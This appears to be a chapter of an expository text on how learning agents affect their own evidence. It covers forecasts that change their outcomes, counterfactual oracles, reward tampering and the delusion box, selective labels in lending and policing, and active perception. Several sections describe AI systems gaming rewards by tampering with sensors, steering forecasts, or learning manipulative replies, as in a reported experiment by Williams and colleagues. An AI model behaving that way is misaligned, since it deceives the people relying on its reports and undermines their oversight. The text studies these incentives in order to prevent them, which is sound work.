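When the real chance is also p, the expected score is p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.5 for an event with a 50% chance and approaches 1 as the event becomes certain or impossible. Two honest forecasts can therefore earn different expected scores. If the forecaster can influence the event, it can raise its expected score by making the outcome more predictable.

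Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast, so the real chance of a run is

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be self-consistent, meaning that publishing it makes it correct. The table gives the expected scores for these three forecasts and two exaggerated ones.

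| Published chance of a run | Real chance after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Among the self-consistent forecasts, 10% and 90% score better than 60%. The score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 10%, which probably saves the bank, to 90%, which probably ruins it. If the forecaster can also exaggerate, as in the optimal coin forecast, it scores best by announcing that a run is certain.

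Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this preference for extremes holds for every strictly proper scoring rule. With two outcomes, the best-scoring self-consistent forecast is always the lowest or the highest one available. If there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the outcome, a rule for two outcomes can make the exaggeration as small as you like. But such a rule must penalize an error near some probabilities vastly more than the same error near others, and the preference for extreme forecasts remains. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the exaggeration arbitrarily small in every case.

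Repeated retraining does not reward steering, because it treats the outcomes as fixed while it adjusts the forecast. The final forecast depends on the first one. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% would lead to 10%, and a first forecast of 70% would lead to 90%. The bank may still fail, but the training does not favour that result.

Selecting among trained forecasters could bring the preference back. Suppose the highest self-consistent forecast were 95%, which would score 0.905, instead of 90%. If a company trained forecasters from several starting points and kept the best scorer, it would keep the one that helps cause the run. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) also warns that the problem could arise without gradient-based training, or when a model itself searches for the forecast with the highest expected score. It proposes a zero-sum competition between predictors. If one predictor's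 gain is another's loss, making the event easier for both to predict gives neither an advantage.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes rewarding an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, just for answers that nobody reads. A small random share of its answers goes to an automatic judge, which scores each one against the real outcome once it is known. People read the rest, but the oracle receives no reward for them. With a proper scoring rule, its best policy is to report what would happen if nobody read the answer. The unread answers resemble the hospital's hidden flags, but they also supply the training signal.

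Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies made profits of 0 to 25. If investors read it, a company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a published forecast made 7.8 when the published forecast was 6. The forecast would have to be 10.5 to be correct after publication. Averaged over all the companies, the squared error of a perfectly trained network's published forecasts would be about 19.

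The design therefore suits questions where people want to know what would happen without the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that warnings fit this description, because they are meant to prevent what they predict. An investor who wants to know what the company will actually make needs a different method.

The oracle learns only from unread answers. If 1% of answers go unread, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions, and the people who asked those 1,000 questions get no answer. The judge must measure the outcome automatically and be safe from manipulation. For a question such as whether a medical treatment will work, someone also has to try the treatment in the unread cases. After an answer goes unread, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could predict that people will read the second answer.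 Its own answer would then no longer describe a world without forecasts.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers go unread only in the system's planning model. People can then read every real answer, but the system depends on that model to predict accurately what happens when nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest restricting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. People read these answers before the oracle gets its score, so the method works best for questions where publishing an answer does not change which answer is best.

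### Agents that can alter their own input

An agent that controls its own sensors can change its evidence without changing the world. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an imagined "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to replace its observations with any others. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use it.

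| Agent | What it seeks | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal seeker | Observations that show its goal has been reached | Produces the shortest series of such observations |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a series that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | Observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible | Does not use it consistently |

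The reinforcement learner's decision depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let P be that probability and r the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it would earn without the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, it needs to be at least two-thirds sure.

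Like the newspaper's forecaster, the prediction seeker makes fewer errors in a simpler world. It also creates an extreme self-blinding loop by blocking its own observations. The reinforcement learner needs to replace only its reward and can still see everything else. The knowledge seeker avoids the box because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau offer arguments for these claims rather than full proofs, and the agents are mathematical ideals that no computer could run. The knowledge seeker is also not a complete solution, because an agent whose only goal is to learn has no reason to do useful work or to avoid harm while learning.

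### Drawing the paths from action to reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal influence diagrams to find such problems before training. Each diagram has nodes for the agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. Changing a variable can help the agent earn reward only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward.

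Their example is a robot in a grid of squares that earns reward for each diamond its camera shows in a goal area. Certain squares let it stick pictures of diamonds on its lens. There are two paths to the reward:

action → position of the diamonds → camera image → reward

action → pictures on the lens → camera image → reward

The designer wants the robot to use the upper path, but the robot earns the most reward by covering its camera's whole view with pictures and then walking to the goal area. If the robot also steers by this camera, covering the lens makes its work harder, which partly discourages tampering. Using a separate camera for the reward would remove that discouragement.

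Everitt and colleagues analyse two fixes. One bases the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, so that the reward program can detect that the robot visited the squares with the pictures. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a suitable reward of this kind exists, because the program could reward the robot only for following that policy. But a designer who knew that policy could program it into the robot directly.

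The other repair, credited to Bill Hibbard, bases the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on the camera image. The agent's model is trained to predict future images, and keeping track of where the real diamonds are helps it do so because the robot can remove the pictures later. The reward program must read the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent must have no incentive to change the model that produces them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the model must also be accurate, but argues that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

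Diagrams also show why scoring a system on forecasts nobody reads doesn't reward it for influencing readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the real world, where people read the answer, beside an imagined one where nobody does. The reward depends only on the imagined world, so no path runs from the published answer to the reward.

Everitt and colleagues stress that a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. Ruling one out also requires a diagram with no missing arrows. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a formal definition and an exact graphical test, but only for agents that make a single decision.

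### Whether systems pursue what training rewards

One objection to this analysis is that a trained system need not pursue what its training rewards. The learners that passed Krueger and colleagues' tests could have scored better but never did. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a forecaster trained only on historical data may never learn to consider the effects of its forecasts. Everitt and colleagues say their diagrams cover what the training process rewards, not what the resulting model aims at.

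The objection is correct, so nobody can conclude from a diagram alone that a system is manipulating its evidence. But the same learners failed when the researchers added an outer loop without changing the loss or the rewards. Passing therefore depended on a training detail that an engineer might change for unrelated reasons.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues is more direct evidence. The model learned harmful, manipulative behaviour within a few rounds. They note that this was not guaranteed, because the model had already had safety training, rarely behaved badly at the start and could find better-rated replies only by random variation. A system also doesn't need an explicit plan to pursue an incentive. When the researchers let the trained models write out private reasoning, some of it was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it justified whatever the training had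 rewarded.

### A check in order

**Does a single training score cover the agent's later inputs?** When one score covers a whole conversation, an early reply can raise it by changing what the user says later. A prediction scored on data collected beforehand can't do this, because the data is already fixed. A discount factor of zero usually prevents this, but a published forecast can still change its own outcome, even when each forecast is scored separately.

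**Does any outer selection loop span both an action and its effect on later evidence?** Such loops include population-based training, automatic tuning of settings, and choices made by people. A recommender may learn only from the next click, but if managers compare several versions for three months and keep the one with the best figures, they select for anything that made visitors easier to predict during those months.

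One way to check whether training rewards a system for changing its evidence is to train one version normally and another with the link between those changes and its reward cut. This can be done by swapping environments, scoring only forecasts that nobody has read, or taking the reward from a source the agent cannot alter. The link must be cut during training, because a finished model may keep a habit after the reward for it has gone. If the normal version changes its evidence more, it has probably learned to pursue the incentive. If both versions change it by the same amount, the change is more likely to be accidental, though it may be just as harmful.

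This last comparison is worth making even if the answer to both earlier questions is no, as it was for the Q-learning agents that cooperated. It needs several training runs. If a third of runs go wrong, as with those agents, there is a 13% chance that five runs will all look normal, and about a 2% chance that ten will. Training one version with a deliberately added outer loop can show whether the test can detect the behaviour at all. The versions should be compared at equal accuracy, because cutting the link may slow learning, as it did in the recommender experiment, and a weaker model may cause less shift for that reason alone.

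## Avoiding beliefs that stop the agent from learning

An agent can lose evidence, even if nothing rewards it for doing so, when it stops choosing an option it believes is bad. If trying the option is the only way to learn about it, nothing the agent sees afterwards can correct a mistake. The agent then has a self-confirming belief, which may be false but survives because acting on it prevents the observations that would refute it.

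### An example with two options

In each round, an agent chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option pays one point with probability 0.5. The agent already knows this, so choosing it teaches nothing. The risky option pays one point with probability 0.6, which the agent doesn't know. It starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s successes and f failures with the risky option, it estimates the chance of a payoff as

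(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The agent takes whichever option looks better, and the risky one if they tie. The estimate is below 0.5 whenever failures outnumber successes, so the agent drops the risky option the first time this happens. Let h be the chance that failures ever get one ahead. The first trial fails with probability 0.4, which puts them ahead at once. If it succeeds, failures must first draw level and then go one ahead, and each of these steps has probability h. Therefore

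h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The solutions are 2/3 and 1. The smaller one applies because successes outnumber failures in the long run. The agent therefore has a 2/3 chance of giving up the better option for good, and most agents that give up do so after a single failure. Such an agent estimates the risky option's chance of success at 1/3. It then earns an average of 0.5 points per round, as it expects, although the risky option would have earned it 0.6.

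The rule corrects overestimates of the risky option but not underestimates, because an agent that underestimates the option stops trying it. If the risky option paid with probability 0.4, the agent would be certain to drop it eventually, because continued trials would expose the overestimate. Requiring some trials at the start reduces the problem only gradually. With ten compulsory trials, the chance of eventually dropping the better option is still 41%, and with 100 it is about 3.5%.

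### When giving up is the best policy

The agent in the example considers only the next payoff. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who also considers what each price would reveal about demand. Each price is like one arm of a slot machine, or "bandit". The seller has a finite set of prices, updates by Bayes' rule and discounts future profit. Even with the best possible policy, the seller may settle on the wrong price and never find out. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) says Rothschild called this incomplete learning.

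Discounting has the same effect in the two-option example. Suppose each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. The best policy then allows one more failure and drops the risky option when failures exceed successes by two. The chance of dropping it is (2/3)², or 44%.

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, analysed this kind of choice for a decision-maker who accepts or rejects a series of people. The people are indistinguishable, their chance of success never changes, and the decision-maker learns nothing from a rejection. For a decision-maker who discounts the future, Wei proved that the best policy accepts everyone until the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, then rejects everyone from then on. The threshold starts low and rises as evidence accumulates. If the decision-maker cares only about the average reward over an unlimited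 future, the best policies always keep some chance of acceptance, whatever the evidence so far.

An agent can therefore stop running trials without making a mistake in reasoning. A trial requires a sacrifice now and brings its benefits later, so an agent that gives little weight to later rewards has less reason to run one. An organisation that wants its successors to know the truth may need more trials than such an agent would choose to run.

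### When estimates are treated as certain

Learning can also fade away without the agent dropping any option. Keskin and Zeevi studied agents that estimate an unknown quantity and then act as if the estimate were exact. One of their examples is a doctor who adjusts the dose of a drug around a standard dose with a known effect. Let x be the departure from the standard dose and θ the patients' sensitivity to it:

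extra response = θ × x + noise

Suppose the doctor estimates θ from all past patients and sets the next x to the estimate minus 1. If the estimate is 1, the next patient gets the standard dose, which reveals nothing about θ, so the estimate stays at 1. An estimate of 1.01 is almost as bad, because the doctor then sets x to 0.01 and each patient provides one ten-thousandth of the information available at x = 1.

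Keskin and Zeevi simulated these equations 2,000 times with a true θ of 2.5. In 20% of the runs, the estimate settled near 1 and was still there after 30,000 rounds. Letting θ drift up and down between 2.5 and 4.5 did not reduce this share.

They proved that the estimate can get stuck in this way if the response is linear with normally distributed noise, and the action moves steadily with the estimate and passes through a point where it reveals nothing. If the permitted estimates exclude that point, the estimate converges to the truth. Deliberately varying the action also prevents the problem. Keskin and Zeevi also propose using only recent data for each estimate, which requires no experiments.

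### Beliefs about what others would do

A self-confirming belief can start without an unlucky trial. Suppose an employee never asks for a raise because they believe the boss would fire anyone who did. The boss would in fact agree to a raise. Every year the employee stays silent and keeps the job, as they expected.

Fudenberg and Levine (1993) defined this situation for games in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the players follow their strategies, but they may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each strategy is the best response to what the others would actually do, so this employee would ask.

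As Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out, the definition assumes that the players see how each game ends. It requires beliefs to fit only those endings, so the employee doesn't have to think about what the boss would gain from firing a good worker. Fudenberg and Levine gave conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium should have the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium, but *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to one of their theorems.

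### A fear that an ideal reasoner never tests

Unlimited reasoning power would not solve the problem. AIXI, an idealized agent devised by Marcus Hutter that no computer could run, considers every computable environment, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Its prior depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, roughly the programming language in which it describes environments. When such a prior is used only for prediction, changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice can matter far more for an agent that acts.

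They built what they call a dogmatic prior. It favours some routine, which can be any policy that a computer could follow. Most of its weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the routine, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. They call this outcome "hell". Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the prior gives the hell environment a probability of 1 / (1 + ε). Departing from the routine can earn a reward only if that environment is not the real one, so it is worth at most

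ε / (1 + ε)

which is less than ε. The agent therefore keeps to the routine as long as it expects an average reward above ε from doing so. If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that hell awaits, and it will put up with a routine that earns little more than 1% of the maximum.

The fear never weakens, because while the agent keeps to its routine, it would see the same observations in the hell environment as in the normal ones. In one of the paper's examples, the agent predicts a series of zeros and ones and earns a point for each digit it gets right. A dogmatic prior can keep it in a routine that gets one in three right, although random guessing would get half right.

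The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible actions and observations and that the discount weights on future rewards have a finite sum. In the prediction task, the problem doesn't affect an agent that cares only about its next reward, because hell affects only later rewards. The problem also disappears in a class of environments where the agent can always get back to any situation, provided it looks further and further ahead. A later thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extended the proof to more classes of environment.

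Leike and Hutter regard these priors as unnatural, so the result does not show that a typical agent would behave this way. But they report that attempts to define a natural prior have failed. The agent also could not tell from its records that its fear was unfounded, because they would look the same if hell were real.

### Loans, bail and other selective labels

A bank that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it, just as an agent that chooses the safe option doesn't learn what the risky one would have produced. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. In their example of bail, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that defendant.

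In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated a new bank using American credit scores, which ranged from 300 to 820 in their data. The bank makes a profit if at least 70% of its borrowers repay. It first lends only to people who score above a chosen cut-off, then trains a model on those loans and uses the model to choose later borrowers. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were nearly useless, no matter how many loans it learned from. Lower cut-offs sometimes led to nearly ideal decisions.

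Retraining may not help a bank whose lending rule starts too strict. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that the rule stays too strict if no update accepts anyone the previous version would have rejected. Many learning methods behave this way once they make no errors on their training data, because they change only in response to errors.

Retraining can also strengthen the mistake. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, describe a population in which everyone would repay a loan. One feature is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the rest. The model multiplies this feature by a weight, which cannot be negative, and accepts applicants who score zero or more. If it were trained on everyone, it would set the weight to zero and accept everyone. With any positive weight, it accepts only the 10%. They all repay, so retraining on their outcomes raises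 the weight to its maximum and makes the model more confident about rejecting the other 90%. This happens even though the model doesn't affect anyone's ability to repay.

One remedy keeps the rejected applicants in the training data and assumes the worst outcome for the model within a range of possible repayment rates. If the range is known, the model stays within a bounded distance of the one that full data would give, and this bound grows with the share of applicants rejected and the width of the range. In simulated lending, the method came close to training with every outcome known. It requires no extra loans, but someone has to supply a believable range.

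*Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) models a market in which an applicant refused by one bank may borrow from another at a higher rate, but only the second bank sees the repayments. If the second bank shared its records, the first would get some evidence about the applicants it refused without having to lend to them, although the higher rate may have caused some of the defaults.

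Selective labels also make it hard to compare a model with the people it would replace. Lakkaraju and colleagues address this with a method they call contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter judge releases 70 of a similar 100. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 20 to whom the model gives the highest risk scores. They then compare the failures among the remaining 70 with those among the stricter judge's 70. The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar cases, and it provides no outcomes for defendants whom even the lenient judge would detain. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new statistical methods for evaluating systems with selectively labeled data.

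### Patrols that find crime where they are sent

Police patrols also produce selective feedback. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for recorded crimes in area B. Each day works as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the only officer to the area of that colour.
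2. Return the ball to the urn.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is the share of patrols that area A receives. Ideally, the officer would visit each area in proportion to its crime.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. So there is a 50% chance that one of the two areas will end up with more than three-quarters of the patrols because of early luck.

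If a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, B eventually receives all the patrols. Let x be B's current share of the balls. The chance that the next added ball belongs to B is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

This is greater than x for any share between 0 and 1, so the model tends to move towards B until nothing is left for A.

But this can take extremely long. The ratio of black to red balls grows roughly as the tenth root of the number of red balls. Starting from equal numbers, B would reach 90% only after A's count had grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. With rates this close, no city would ever reach the final result, and early luck would matter more. The process is much faster if the crime rates differ more or if the model discards old records.

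Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug crime from earlier work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The estimated rates were 3.69 and 2.82 crimes per day, so the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. When 1% of the balls disappeared each day, the first area ended up with nearly all the patrols within 1,000 days.

Reports from residents reduce the error because they do not depend on where the officer goes. If reports match the real crime rates and count as much as police discoveries, the model's formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols.

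### Correcting the patrol records

The correction discards a larger share of the crimes found in heavily patrolled areas. After discovering a crime, the model draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two colours differ. Suppose two areas have equal crime rates, and A receives 90% of patrols. In 1,000 days with a 10% discovery rate, the officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The model keeps a tenth of the crimes from A and nine-tenths of those from B, which leaves about nine from each.

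In simulations, the corrected urn approached the right shares. The method also works on the data given to PredPol, a commercial program for planning patrols, without changing the program. In 300 simulated years, PredPol's allocations varied wildly from run to run. With the correction, they varied around the right values, though still with a lot of noise.

Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the model's assumptions are open to dispute. The most important one is that discoveries and reports reflect the real crime rates, despite considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime. Suppose drug dealing is equally common in two areas, but happens on the street in A and indoors in B, so officers find twice as much in A. The correction would then send two-thirds of patrols to A, because it removes the effect of how often officers visit but not of how easily they find crime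 once there.

The urn model also uses only crime counts, while real systems may use other information. Its crime rates are fixed, so patrols can't deter crime. Deterrence would reduce discoveries in heavily patrolled areas, which would work against the runaway effect. Sending patrols in proportion to crime is a debatable aim, because it ignores how much good a patrol does and how residents feel about it. The model shows that a feedback loop can arise even when officers record crime accurately, but it can't establish how much of a real city's patrol pattern comes from one.

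### Rules for continued exploration

Each of the usual remedies keeps some chance of trying an option that currently looks bad, or makes better use of past trials. Keskin and Zeevi trace the idea of scheduled experiments to Herbert Robbins in 1952.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Cost | Ethical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trials | Estimates approach the truth if trials never end | Trials continue after the answer is clear | Chance decides who bears a risk |
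| Optimism about the untried | Neglected options get another chance | Many trials of bad options | The least familiar people or places bear most of the trials |
| Posterior sampling | An option is retried as long as the agent thinks it could be best | Retries may be very rare after bad luck | Similar people may be treated differently |
| Weighting by the probability of observation | Estimates are right on average if every case had a known chance of being observed | High uncertainty where that chance was small | Someone must still bear the trials |

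These guarantees assume that payoffs stay the same and that a bad trial does no lasting damage.

The simplest form of random trial is ε-greedy, which chooses at random in a fixed share of rounds. If that share is 10%, the agent in the two-option example would try the risky option in at least 5% of rounds, and its estimate would approach 0.6. But it would also keep taking the safe option in 5% of rounds after learning that the risky one is better. Choosing at random less often over time reduces this waste but slows learning. If the chance of a random choice in round t is 1/t, the agent makes about 7 random choices in the first 1,000 rounds and 14 in the first million.

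Optimistic methods give each option a bonus for uncertainty. A common formula for an option's score is

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the option. While the agent neglects an option, n stays the same and t grows, so the bonus eventually brings the agent back. If the risky option paid with probability 0.4, though, the agent would try it roughly 1,800 times in the first 10,000 rounds.

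Posterior sampling, proposed by William Thompson in 1933, draws one possible payoff probability from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. After one failure, the agent in the example would have a 25% chance of drawing a value above 0.5 and trying the risky option again. After ten failures in a row, the chance would be 1 in 2,048. The chance never reaches zero, but a strongly pessimistic prior can make it take a very long time for the agent to try the option again.

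Insurers face the same choice when they decide which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that always investigating the claims most likely to be fraudulent can prevent an insurer from learning what fraud looks like. It proposes choosing claims at random, with more suspicious claims more likely to be chosen.

Weighting the results afterward corrects for uneven trials. Suppose a bank lends to 5% of its 1,000 low-scoring applicants, chosen at random, and 30 of the 50 borrowers repay. Each borrower represents 20 applicants, so the bank estimates that 600 of the 1,000 would have repaid. The standard error is about seven percentage points, so the true repayment rate could still be above the 70% the bank needs. Discarding some of the crimes found in heavily patrolled areas is also a form of weighting.

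Weighting fails for people who had no chance of acceptance, because there are no observed outcomes to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests using experts' decisions in place of some of the missing outcomes, in cases where the experts consistently agree. This is sensible if they agree because they know something, but if they share a prejudice, the model would learn that too.

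Kilbertus and colleagues note that a bank can accept all the applicants it expects to repay and give the rest a small chance of a loan, rather than treating everyone at random. Accepting every twentieth low-scoring applicant could also work, so the selection doesn't even have to be random. The researchers consider it unethical, however, to release defendants by the toss of a coin. A bad experimental loan harms both the bank that made it and the borrower, but when a court releases someone dangerous, the victim had no part in the decision.

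### When a trial can do permanent harm

Exploration rules work by repeating trials, which is dangerous if a single trial can end in disaster. An agent with a 1% chance of taking some irreversible action at each step is more than 99% likely to have taken it after 500 steps. Posterior sampling would not protect the agent with the dogmatic prior. Even if the agent were 99% sure that leaving its routine leads to hell, it would leave the first time it sampled one of the other environments.

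Suppose a new option is either harmless or a trap, and the agent can find out only by trying it. Before the first trial, the agent has the same evidence in both cases, so the probability r that it ever tries the option must also be the same. The agent therefore has probability r of being caught if the option is a trap, and probability 1 − r of never finding out if the option is harmless. Reducing one of these risks increases the other by the same amount.

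Whether an agent should try a new option depends on the stakes. Suppose the current option yields a reward of 0.5 per round, and the new one yields either 0.6 per round forever or, if it is a trap, nothing forever. Trying the new option is worthwhile in the long run only if the chance of a trap is below 1 in 6. An agent that puts the chance at 20% should refuse, even though the option may be safe and the agent will never find out.

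Adding exploration to AIXI runs into this problem. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, but only by taking actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position. An agent in an inescapable trap can meet it easily, since no other policy would do better there.

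An agent can sometimes reduce the danger by getting evidence from a safer source. A bank could start with a small loan, and a court could study defendants whom more lenient judges have already released. This evidence may mislead, because people may repay a small loan but not a large one, and the lenient judges may have seen different defendants. A bank that relies on small loans should therefore increase them in stages and check at each stage whether borrowers still repay as it expected from the smaller loans.

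## Choosing where to look

A bank has to lend money to learn whether an applicant will repay, but many agents can gather evidence more easily by moving a camera, running a test or opening a file. Each of these actions still takes time and shows only part of what is there. In active perception, an agent chooses its actions for the information they will provide.

### Sensing as a decision

Bajcsy (1988), in *Active Perception*, criticised researchers for building machines that analysed whatever images reached them. People move their heads, refocus their eyes and put on spectacles: "We do not just see, we look." Bajcsy (1989), in *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics*, adds that a robot can do this with an ordinary camera if it aims the camera according to what it has worked out so far. It does not need a sensor that sends out signals, such as radar.

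*Revisiting active perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2017) defines an active perceiver as an agent that knows why it wants to sense something, then chooses what to sense and how, when and where to do it. A security camera that sweeps a car park on a timer does not qualify, because it has no reason for any particular look.

Bajcsy and colleagues give the example of a robot that needs a knife to cut the cucumber for a Greek salad. The robot first searches the parts of the table where a knife is likely to be. If it finds none, it can view the table from another side or move things around, since the knife may be behind the bowl. They suggest using a program that recognises knives with 90% accuracy to decide where to look more closely. Such a program would not be enough by itself, because the robot would act on the wrong object one time in ten.

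### The loop

An active perceiver holds a belief, predicts what each available look could show, takes the look that scores best, and updates its belief. *Rendering-Free Lookahead for Question-Guided Active Vision* (Sakamoto, Azuma and colleagues, 2026) applies this loop to a camera that moves around a room to answer a question, such as whether a mug is empty.

The agent starts with the question and its most recent images. It has ten possible moves, six that shift the camera and four that turn it. For each move, a vision-language model (a language model that can also read images) estimates the chance that the new view would be good enough to answer the question. The agent makes the move with the highest estimate, takes a new image and repeats the process, for up to 25 moves.

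The difficult step is predicting how useful a view will be before the camera has captured it. For training, the researchers used scanned rooms where software could draw the view after every possible move. An existing model rated those views, and they trained a copy of it to predict the ratings from the images the agent already had.

### Information gain and value of information

An agent can score a look by how much it should learn or by how much better it should then choose. Expected information gain measures the learning:

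information gain = entropy now − expected entropy after the look

Entropy, measured in bits, is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all possibilities, where p is the probability of each. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit. IEEE's *Active Perception* lists expected entropy reduction among the usual criteria for choosing a sensor's next action.

The value of information measures the improvement in the choice:

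value of information = expected reward of the best choice after the look − expected reward of the best choice now

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and an agent earns a reward of 1 for choosing the right door. Before choosing, the agent can take looks, each of which subtracts 0.1 from its total reward. Each look independently indicates the right door 80% of the time.

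| Looks, fixed in advance | Information gained | Chance of choosing correctly | Reward after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.28 bits | 80% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.46 bits | 80% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.59 bits | 89.6% | 0.60 |

The second look by itself adds 0.18 bits of information but no expected reward, because neither result gives the agent a reason to switch doors. If the second look agrees with the first, the agent keeps the same door. If it disagrees, the doors are equally likely again, so switching wouldn't help. The agent should therefore stop after one look.

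The second look can still be useful as a step towards a third. If each look reduced the payoff by only 0.05, the agent could keep looking until the looks favouring one door outnumbered those favouring the other by two. This would take 2.9 looks on average and give an average net payoff of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for a single look. An agent that considered only the benefit of the next look would stop too early.

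Reading a random serial number on one of the doors can also yield many bits and be worthless. A check can be valuable even if it yields little information. If a building has a 1% chance of being on fire, a perfect check yields only 0.08 bits on average. But if an unnoticed fire costs 1,000 and calling the fire brigade in time costs 50 in all, the check lowers the expected cost from 10 to 0.5. Information gain is useful when nobody yet knows what decisions the information will serve, but the value of information is a better guide once the decision is known.

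### When to refuse free information

A free second look at the doors would neither raise nor lower the expected reward. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent, meaning one that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and maximises expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points out that Hosiasson had made an early version of the argument in 1931.

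The proof is short. Whatever the look shows, the agent can still make the choice it would have made without looking, so the best choice given each result is at least as good. Averaged over the results,

expected reward of choosing after the look ≥ expected reward of choosing now

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set a different tax policy in each state. It can do at least as well as it would with a single national policy, because it could choose that policy for every state. The theorem holds in expectation, so a particular look can still mislead, as one in five does in the door example.

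Avoiding information can be rational when one of the theorem's conditions fails. Looking may use up resources or change the outcome. The agent may also handle evidence badly, as GPT-OSS-20B did with wrong drafts that an ideal agent could have read without harm.

Ahmed and Salow describe a more disputed exception, a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no marks. A glance shows the position only to within one step. You can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the position is odd, or for a similar bet on even. Without looking, you would decline both. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so you back even and lose. You would lose in the same way at every position, so looking is certain to cost you 60 cents.

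The example works only if you cannot tell exactly what the glance taught you. If you knew that it had narrowed the hand's position to 52, 53 or 54, you could work out that the hand was at 53. Some philosophers think people can always tell what their evidence is. If they are right, the example fails. A program that stores the exact range its sensor reported could also avoid the problem. Ahmed and Salow replace Good's advice with the advice to make your action depend on the answer to a question, and to look only when looking is a way of doing that.

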